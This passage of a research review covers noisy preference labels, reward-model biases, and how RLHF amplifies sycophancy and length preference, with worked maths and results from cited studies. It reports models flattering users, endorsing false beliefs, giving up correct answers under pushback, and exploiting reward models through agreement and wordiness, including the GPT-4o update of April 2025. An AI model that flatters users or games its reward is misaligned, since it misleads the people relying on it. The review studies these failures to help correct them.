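The difference is clearest in HalfCheetah with 40% of the labels wrong. When the errors were spread uniformly, the robot still learned to run to some extent, reaching a return of 309. It learned almost nothing when the same number of errors fell on pairs that the reward model was unsure about.

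The result on Walker was the opposite. Seven of the eight structured patterns did less harm than uniform errors at an error rate of 20%, and six did at 30%. Even the adversarial pattern, which Li and colleagues designed to get past RIME's filter, did less harm than uniform errors at all four rates. Across the three tasks, the structured patterns led to a lower average return than uniform errors in 65 of 96 comparisons.

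Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In Quadruped at 10%, for example, the returns were 575 ± 270 with uniform errors and 460 ± 240 with the uncertainty pattern, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Walker at 30%, the magnitude pattern's lead over uniform errors is about 2.9 times its standard error. That would be fairly strong evidence from a single comparison, but it is one of the largest differences among many.

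The uncertainty pattern is likely to be harmful partly because the reward model learns most from labels on pairs where its predictions are uncertain. In B-Pref's Quadruped task, choosing these pairs for evaluation worked better than choosing pairs at random. Clips can also differ in quality even when the reward model gives them similar scores, as it may do with a stumble and a stride early in training.

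The distance pattern puts errors on clips that really are alike. Such clips usually earn similar rewards, and a reward model can't easily give very different scores to nearly identical clips. But small differences sometimes matter a lot. When a robot arm uses a hammer, for example, a slight difference in movement may determine whether it hits the nail. In that task, the average return was 1,378 with distance errors at a rate of only 10%, compared with 4,058 with uniform errors.

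### The filter can make things worse

The collapse in HalfCheetah depended on RIME. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with PEBBLE, which has no filter, its return was 188 with the uncertainty pattern and 234 with uniform errors. The distance hybrid reduced RIME's return to zero, but PEBBLE reached 280 with it.

Seven structured patterns of wrong labels did more harm than uniform errors in 58 of 84 comparisons for RIME and in 48 of 84 for PEBBLE, the latter not far from an even split. A likely explanation is that wrong labels on uncertain pairs pass RIME's filter and the reward model learns from them. Correct labels would then conflict with the model's predictions, so RIME would discard or reverse them.

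The pattern can still matter without a filter. The hybrid of magnitude and uncertainty harmed PEBBLE more than uniform errors did in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, Li and colleagues chose the hybrid's weights separately for each task and error rate, after trying several values with RIME. The hybrid may therefore look more harmful than it would have with weights fixed in advance.

A developer therefore can't decide whether to use a method like RIME from the error rate alone. RIME helped a great deal with random errors in Cheng and colleagues' tests, but when errors cluster on uncertain pairs, it can do worse than an algorithm that treats every label as correct.

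### Many mistakes on nearly identical pairs

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, as evaluators. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and the evaluator compares two images and picks the one with the more upright pole. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was wrong on 46% of pairs. A system trained on its labels still learned the task, with a return of −201, while one trained with the same rate of uniform errors failed, with a return of −2,237.

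Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's mistakes involved similar images. In one example, the poles in the two images lean in opposite directions at almost the same angle. Picking the wrong one as more upright does little harm, because the two positions are about equally good. The labels on clearly different images were accurate enough for learning the task.

The pattern of errors did not always help. Larger models made fewer errors in CartPole, but their errors did more harm than the same number of uniform ones. With a 7% error rate, the return was −158 for the model's labels and −22 for uniform errors. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, no model's labels were good enough to teach it. One model judged that the ball was out of view when it was already in the goal, the outcome the task rewards. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each,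 so these comparisons are weak evidence.

An experiment with human labelers gave similar evidence. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students gave 100 labels, and nearly 40% disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. The robot trained with RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips, and did much better than the one trained with PEBBLE.

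If those errors had been random, 100 labels would have been worth only about four clean ones, according to the estimate from Chowdhury and colleagues' work. More likely, many of the students' errors were on close pairs, or the students noticed something about a good backflip that the experts' formula missed, in which case some of their "errors" were not errors.

### A shift that never reverses a preference

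*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of corruption in reward models for language. Evaluators rated pairs of answers on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, where the sign shows which answer is better and the size shows by how much. The reward model learned both the scores and the boundaries between ratings.

The first kind of corruption replaced a rating with one drawn at random from the whole scale. The second, which the paper calls systematic shift noise, moved a rating one step up or down with equal probability. Without corruption, accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons, was 84.3%.

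| Share of ratings corrupted | Random replacement | One-step shift |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Shifting all the ratings did no visible harm, while replacing half of them at random caused a drop of almost nine percentage points. The difference makes sense if we count reversed preferences instead of changed ratings. A one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse a preference. Random replacement reverses a clear preference three times in seven, so replacing half the ratings reverses about 21% of clear preferences.

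Afsharrad and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that the learned boundaries absorb systematic biases, because it shifts ratings up as often as down. The version they tested also forces the boundaries to be symmetrical around zero, which prevents them from absorbing a consistent bias toward one side. The experiment is better evidence that small random errors in the strength of a preference are harmless. Accuracy was lower with 75% of ratings shifted than with all of them shifted, which suggests that differences of about four points between runs can arise by chance.

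Neither kind of corruption depends on what the answers say. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does allow errors to depend on content, using a neural network to estimate how likely each label is to have been flipped given the pair of answers. But it assumes that people's own judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model and that errors come from outside, through distraction or tampering. If an evaluator sincerely prefers longer answers, that preference is part of the judgement, so a method built on this assumption isn't designed to correct it.

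### How many labels in public datasets are wrong?

Some estimates of label error in real datasets are very high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
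| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Cleanlab usually trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and flags examples where it confidently predicts a different label. A flag therefore means the label is surprising, and Pan and colleagues describe the flagged examples only as potentially wrong.

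Much of the difference between datasets may arise because the method scores one answer at a time. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings for individual answers, such as a helpfulness score, which a classifier can reasonably predict from the answer alone. HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons, where an answer's label depends on the answer it was compared with.

A classifier that sees only one of the two answers being compared will disagree with many labels even if every label is correct. Suppose each answer competes against another drawn independently from the same range of quality. The best such classifier predicts a win if the answer is better than the median, and it will disagree with 25% of the labels. If answers to the same prompt are similar in quality and most of the variation is between prompts, the disagreement approaches 50%. Cleanlab flags only some disagreements,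 so these figures don't predict how many labels it would flag in HH-RLHF, but they show why the 39% it flagged can't be taken as the share of labels that are wrong.

The estimates can also be too low. If most evaluators share a bias, the classifier will learn it and assign the biased labels high probability. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their own filtering method may fail in a similar way when errors follow the same regularities as correct labels. Their method discards the share of data that Cleanlab flags, so it also discards good labels when the estimate is too high.

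Some labels may not have a stable correct value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The typical person gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset, and on about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Some of these differences may be justified, because prompts with similar wording can deserve different scores. But when a person's judgement changes from one occasion to the next, we can't tell from a single label which judgement, if either, was wrong.

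## What happens when evaluators reward agreement?

Evaluators who reward agreement favour whichever side of a debate the user is on. If one user says that a new tax will help the poor and another says that it will hurt them, these evaluators prefer the answer that agrees with the user in each case. A reward model can learn this bias, just as it can learn a preference for length, because the user's belief and the answer's endorsement of it both appear in the text.

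Agreement is often correct, which makes the bias hard to measure. If the user is right, a truthful answer agrees with them.

### Do evaluators prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues made an early attempt to separate agreement from other qualities. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' comparisons, and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression on those labels correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

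All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, so evaluators did prefer agreement, but only modestly.

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreement is wrong, using 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared an answer that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. The endorsements were unusually persuasive, because each was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers still usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. A different reward model, used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, scored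 the endorsement higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction came without an explanation, that model scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time, probably because it rewards detail as well as agreement.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how much each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

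| Dataset | Winner agrees more | Equal | Winner agrees less | More agreeable answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

These figures don't control for other qualities of the answers, and much of the preference for agreement was justified. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in all three datasets. The datasets differed more when agreement was likely to be wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but was 2.3 points lower than its loss rate in Community Alignment.

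Chatbot Arena's figure may be high because its voters judge answers to their own prompts, a practice that Lambert questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when users do this, because mistaken users will tend to favour answers that share their mistake. The three datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether this practice explains the high figure.

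People also rate agreement highly when it concerns their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People rated the agreeable version 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again, although it left them less willing to make amends. But the experiment had no neutral version, and the critical version took its position before hearing what had happened, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of unfair criticism.

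### Why a small preference grows in training

In the idealised form of RLHF, training maximises the average learned reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) the learned reward. The best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve for r(y), which gives λ·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ·log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any other policy q leaves λ·log Z − λ·KL(q ‖ π). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals π, so no other policy does better.

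Now let t = 1/λ be the optimisation pressure, which is zero for the starting model and grows as the penalty weakens. (Shapira and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with an evaluator's noise level.) Let g(y) be any behaviour we can measure, such as 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Its average after training is

E_t[g] = E₀[g·exp(t·r)] / E₀[exp(t·r)]

where E₀ is an average over the starting model's answers and E_t an average over the trained model's. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

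dE_t[g]/dt = E_t[g·r] − E_t[g]·E_t[r] = Cov_t(g, r)

At t = 0 this is the covariance under the starting model, so for small t the behaviour changes by about t·Cov₀(g, r). A behaviour becomes more common at first if answers that show it tend to score higher than the starting model's other answers, whatever the reason.

If the starting model agrees in a share p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest, the covariance is

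p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

Shapira and colleagues call the second factor the mean gap. The first factor is largest when p is one half and is zero when the model never agrees, so training can do little to amplify a particular mistake that the model rarely endorses.

Suppose the model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers 0.2 higher than corrections. The reward model would learn this gap from evaluators who preferred the endorsement 55% of the time. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/λ), as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation.

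| KL penalty λ | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

The first-order formula correctly predicts 23% at a λ of 1, but its prediction of 52% at 0.1 is too low because the covariance grows as agreement becomes more common. The table would be the same if answers also differed in other ways, provided the scores varied equally in both groups. The last row uses the same penalty as Malik and colleagues' training runs, but the comparison is loose because reward models score on different scales and real training may stop well short of the optimum.

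Best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model scores N answers and the system keeps the highest, follows a similar rule. The change in a behaviour is N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the order of the scores matters, so if every agreeing answer scored above every correction, taking the best of 16 would raise agreement from 20% to 97%, however small the gap. If other qualities spread the scores along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an average gap of 0.2 would raise agreement to only about 26%.

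### From biased comparisons to a gap in reward

Shapira and colleagues relate the mean gap to how evaluators choose between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. They prove that if the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the evaluators' choices, the mean gap equals the log-odds that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs.

Evaluators who reward agreement may also reward accuracy. If endorsing a user's mistake adds 0.2 to an answer's score and correcting it adds 0.5, corrections score 0.3 higher. Training then makes agreement with mistakes rarer, though the bias weakens this improvement. Such agreement becomes more common only where evaluators reward it more than the correction, which is most likely where they can't tell that the user is wrong.

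Counting wins is not enough to predict whether agreeing answers will score higher on average than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are polished and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the rest are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of these comparisons, yet their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because the crude answers' large disadvantage outweighs the polished answers' small advantage.

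But the mean gap determines whether agreement rises or falls only when optimisation is weak. Under Shapira and colleagues' exact condition, agreement grows when the average of exp(r/λ) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections. This average gives more weight to top scores as the penalty λ falls. In the example, agreement declines slightly if λ is above about 10. It rises from 20% to 25% if λ is 1, and to 93% if λ is 0.1, because training replaces crude endorsements with polished ones. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect agreement to fall in both of these cases.

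When no set of scores can reproduce the evaluators' choices, the theory guarantees a gap only if the bias exceeds a margin. Suppose all the real and fitted probabilities for these pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by two percentage points on average. The average log-odds must then exceed 0.22, which is equivalent to evaluators preferring agreement about 56% of the time. This is roughly the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, so a bias of realistic size could be too small for the guarantee to apply, though it might still produce a gap.

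### Gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Agreement received a higher mean reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar figures for all three reward models.

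They then sampled answers from a different language model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answer agreed more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often on the others. The gap therefore predicts the direction of change even for another model's answers. But the same reward model produced the gap and picked the answers, so the test provides little evidence about whether evaluators' bias caused the gap.

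Some of the gap may also come from style. The instruction to support the user could produce a warmer tone, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. Also, not every prompt contains a mistake. One of their three sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

Since the gap favoured correction on most prompts, how training affects overall agreement depends on the mix of prompts. A version of one model trained with reinforcement learning agreed more often than its predecessor, but this was a single pair of models.

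To prevent the growth, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = max(0, λ·log(M₁/M₀))

M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/λ) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. In the first example, the penalty is 0.2, the size of the gap, and agreement stays at 20% for any λ. The policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

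The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy already in the starting model. It also requires a way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, and training against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest a single value for all prompts, which keeps agreement level on average but lets it rise on some of them. They haven't tested their formula, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

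### Training harder against the reward model

Overoptimisation can happen without any bias in the evaluators. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised harder against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. An imperfect reward model scores some answers too highly, and optimisation makes those answers more common. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem.

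A shared preference for agreement can cause the same divergence, but more labels from the same evaluators won't help. In the example with a gap of 0.2, suppose each endorsement of a mistake reduces true reward by 1. Lowering the penalty to 0.05 then raises the average learned score by 0.15 and lowers the average true reward by 0.73.

Sharma and colleagues tested very strong selection by having a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 answers about each of their hardest misconceptions. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth would have picked a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the misconceptions, because no truthful answer was available for those. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75%.

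Their other results were mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. When the same reward model instead picked the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Both outcomes are consistent with the covariance formula, since the change depends on the starting model's answers and the prompts as well as the reward model.

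AI evaluators can introduce a bias toward agreement through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for social harmony had the AI judge reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained a small language model using each set of instructions, and using an opposite set that played the value down. The table shows how much more often training with the original instructions led to inappropriate agreement than training with the opposite set.

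| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

The difference was still growing when training ended, but it was small compared with the overall rate of about 38% for a model trained with neutral instructions. The researchers had also picked values that seemed likely to cause the problem. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

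### How much sycophancy comes from evaluators?

If evaluators' bias were the main cause of sycophancy in real models, sycophancy should increase sharply when developers train on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Before preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. On three tests of sycophancy, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the versions trained on preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Across all nine, the average change was only 0.3 points.

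This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, or even the main one in these models. It is weaker evidence about human evaluators, because AI models supplied much of the preference data. Fine-tuning may also pass on a bias from earlier preference training, since other AI models that had been through it wrote many of the example answers.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models from five lineages. They found that giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before fine-tuning but present in every version after it. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models often abandoned correct answers even before fine-tuning. However, their test used a series of increasingly forceful objections, and models at that stage often produced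 malformed text, so the two studies may not have measured quite the same thing. Under either result, the behaviour can appear without preference training.

Even when a model agrees with users more after preference training, evaluators' taste for agreement may not be the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines OLMo 3, an open model that gave up correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yet the preferred answers in its training data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

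The researchers traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model deferred to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the trained model picked up this tendency even though the answers looked neutral. Training on only that half of the data produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

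A developer can learn only a limited amount by checking the comparisons for bias. Shapira and colleagues' theory connects evaluators' choices on a prompt to the learned reward on that same prompt. OLMo 3's training data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact, so its behaviour in such conversations came from generalisation, which the theory doesn't cover.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

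The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

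The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check," and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

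The covariance formula shows how a modest change in weighting could have done this. Suppose the main signal favours corrections by 0.5 and the thumbs ratings favour agreement by 1. If the ratings make up 30% of the combined reward, corrections are still ahead by 0.05. At 40%, agreement is ahead by 0.1, and stronger optimisation makes it more common instead of less. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither the weights nor the gaps.)

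The user trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. The votes in Frick and colleagues' study have a similar weakness.

The case is weaker evidence about the size of evaluators' bias, or even about its role. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons used to train most reward models. A user rates one answer at a time, so the user's generosity doesn't cancel out as it would in a comparison, and the users who click may not be typical.

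## What happens when evaluators prefer longer answers?

A preference for length is easier to study than a preference for agreement, because length can be measured by counting words. But it is hard to tell how much of the preference is a mistake, since an answer that explains more is often better.

### How large is the preference?

The simplest measure of this preference is how often evaluators choose the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses HH-RLHF comparisons for testing, and evaluators chose the longer answer in 58% of them. If length were the only difference, this would correspond to a reward gap of 0.32. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites similar figures for a language model told to prefer longer answers, which agreed with people's choices 57.1% of the time in Chatbot Arena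 and 57.7% in PRISM.

Researchers usually report the correlation between an answer's length and the score a reward model gives it. In 2023, *A Long Way to Go* showed that optimising for length was a significant factor behind RLHF's reported improvements. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the correlations in that study were 0.72, 0.67 and 0.55 on three datasets.

Recent figures are mostly lower. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on a synthetic training dataset, reports a correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 for an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, but only 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. These studies used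 different answers and different kinds of correlation, so they are only rough evidence of a trend.

Training a system on scores that favor longer answers lengthens its answers, but by varying amounts. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which the average answer grew from 198 tokens (words or parts of words) to 261. In their own experiment, the average grew only from 192 to 204, though they cut answers off at 256 tokens during training.

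Longer answers also make a system look better in tests, because the AI judges that compare its answers with reference answers tend to favour length. A length-controlled win rate corrects for this by fitting a regression to the judge's choices and removing the part that depends on length. The correction is incomplete. In one test, changing only how long a model was told to make its answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

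*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each answer with a reference of similar length. Models trained with DPO improved less by this measure than by the ordinary win rate, so part of their apparent improvement came from length.

### When a longer answer deserves to win

Hu and colleagues argue that judges respond mainly to how much information an answer contains. They had GPT-4 write answers in several styles and then judge each against its ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times were longer but no more informative, and they won less than half the time. Answers padded with unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones.

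This judge didn't reward length alone. But crude padding is easy to notice, so the experiment doesn't rule out a milder bias toward wordiness. It is also better evidence about AI evaluators than about people.

If longer answers tend to be better, we can't measure the bias from the correlation between length and learned score. Suppose true reward rises by 0.3 on average for every 100 extra words, because longer answers tend to cover more, and evaluators add an undeserved 0.2. The learned score then rises by 0.5 per 100 words. The comparisons would look the same whether all or none of that 0.5 were deserved.

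A developer who subtracts the whole 0.5 will overcorrect, replacing the bias toward longer answers with a larger bias toward shorter ones. If two answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer, the original reward model scores the longer one 0.6 higher, while the corrected model scores it 0.9 lower.

Researchers need independent evidence of quality to tell whether a preference for longer answers is deserved. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check. For each problem, they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it sees.

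None of the five reward models passed. The DeBERTa model usually preferred the correct answer when it was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. A correct answer's wordiness is a poor reason to prefer a wrong one, although a reader might reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct answers.

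Skywork-Llama-8B was among the models that penalised wordiness, even though its scores correlated positively with length on RewardBench 2. A developer who looked only at the correlation would have corrected this model in the wrong direction.

Matched answers are harder to construct for open-ended questions. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead collects real votes in which people preferred the shorter of two answers, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These pairs can show that a reward model favours length, but not that it has overcorrected, because a model that always chose the shorter answer would score perfectly.

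### Correcting for length

A developer can balance the data by selecting comparisons so that longer answers win about as often as shorter ones. *A Long Way to Go* tested this on the three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to web questions, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points on the second dataset and by 6.9 on the third, where the correlation hardly changed.

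Some loss of accuracy is expected when the test labels share the bias, but Bu and colleagues also found that balancing the data led to worse results after training. An AI judge preferred the system trained on balanced data in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected system in 45%. Training on balanced data also shortened answers to 125 tokens, from 198 before reinforcement learning.

One way to correct for length bias is to give the reward model two outputs, or heads, whose sum is trained to predict the evaluators' choices. Training also pushes the first head's score to correlate with length and the second's to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the first head and uses the second as the reward. In the original tests, this largely preserved accuracy and produced better answers at any given length. Bu and colleagues found no advantage over an uncorrected reward model on WebGPT,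 but they compared the systems at a fixed point in training rather than at equal length.

Discarding the length head also removes any credit an answer deserves for being longer. Lamparth and colleagues report that both balancing and the two-headed design more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where evaluators favoured the longer answer. Bu and colleagues instead keep the length head and learn how much weight to give it for each prompt. An AI judge preferred the resulting system in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 28%.

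**Fitting the bias as a curve.** The two-headed design removes only a straight-line relationship between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues allow for a curve, in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias.
2. Train a small network that sees only an answer's length, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score.
3. Continue training the reward model on the comparisons, with a penalty for any correlation between its score and the small network's output. The two networks take turns, switching every eight training steps, so that the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

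The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes sloping down slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct long answers too much or short ones too little.

The table shows results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures show how often each reward model agreed with the evaluators. The last two describe a language model after DPO training on labels from that reward model.

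| Correction | All pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| Two heads | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

The fitted curve lowered overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the trained model wrote shorter answers that the judge preferred. With another base model, Gemma2-9B, overall accuracy rose by 0.9 points and the length-controlled win rate by 2.1.

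An unbiased reward model can agree with evaluators more often on pairs where the longer answer won than on pairs where the shorter one did. Suppose the longer answer is better by 1 in 60% of pairs and worse by 1 in the rest, and evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry formula with no length preference. A perfect reward model would agree with them in 80% of the pairs where the longer answer won, and in 64% of the others. Zhao and colleagues treat similar accuracy on the two groups as a sign of success, but the uncorrected model's uneven accuracy does not prove that it was biased. The win rates are better evidence that the correction helped. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer more detailed answers.

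Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, also avoid assuming a straight-line relationship between length and score. They group answers by length and penalise the reward model if its scores are distributed differently from group to group. If longer answers really are better, this also removes credit they deserve. In a second version, they apply the penalty separately to winning and losing answers, which lets longer answers score higher overall if they win more often. Both versions did better than a fixed length penalty in their tests.

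**Removing a direction inside the model.** Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Just before producing a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. They average these lists over the wordy correct answers to the mathematics problems, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the difference to length one. This gives a direction p that roughly represents wordiness. Replacing h with

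h − (p·h)p

removes whatever part of the representation lies along that direction, and the model then computes its score as usual.

Because this removes the model's sensitivity to wordiness, it can correct a bias in either direction. It cut the DeBERTa model's correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.27 to 0.31. In the mathematics test, it narrowed the gaps between concise and wordy answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, about the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard.

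When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model.

### How removing one bias can expose another

A reward model usually has several biases, and they can offset one another. Suppose half of a system's answers contain hedges such as "I'm not certain, but", and hedged answers are 40 words longer on average. The reward model subtracts 0.2 for a hedge and adds 0.5 per 100 words. The extra length adds 0.2 on average, so the two biases cancel and training leaves the share of hedged answers at 50%.

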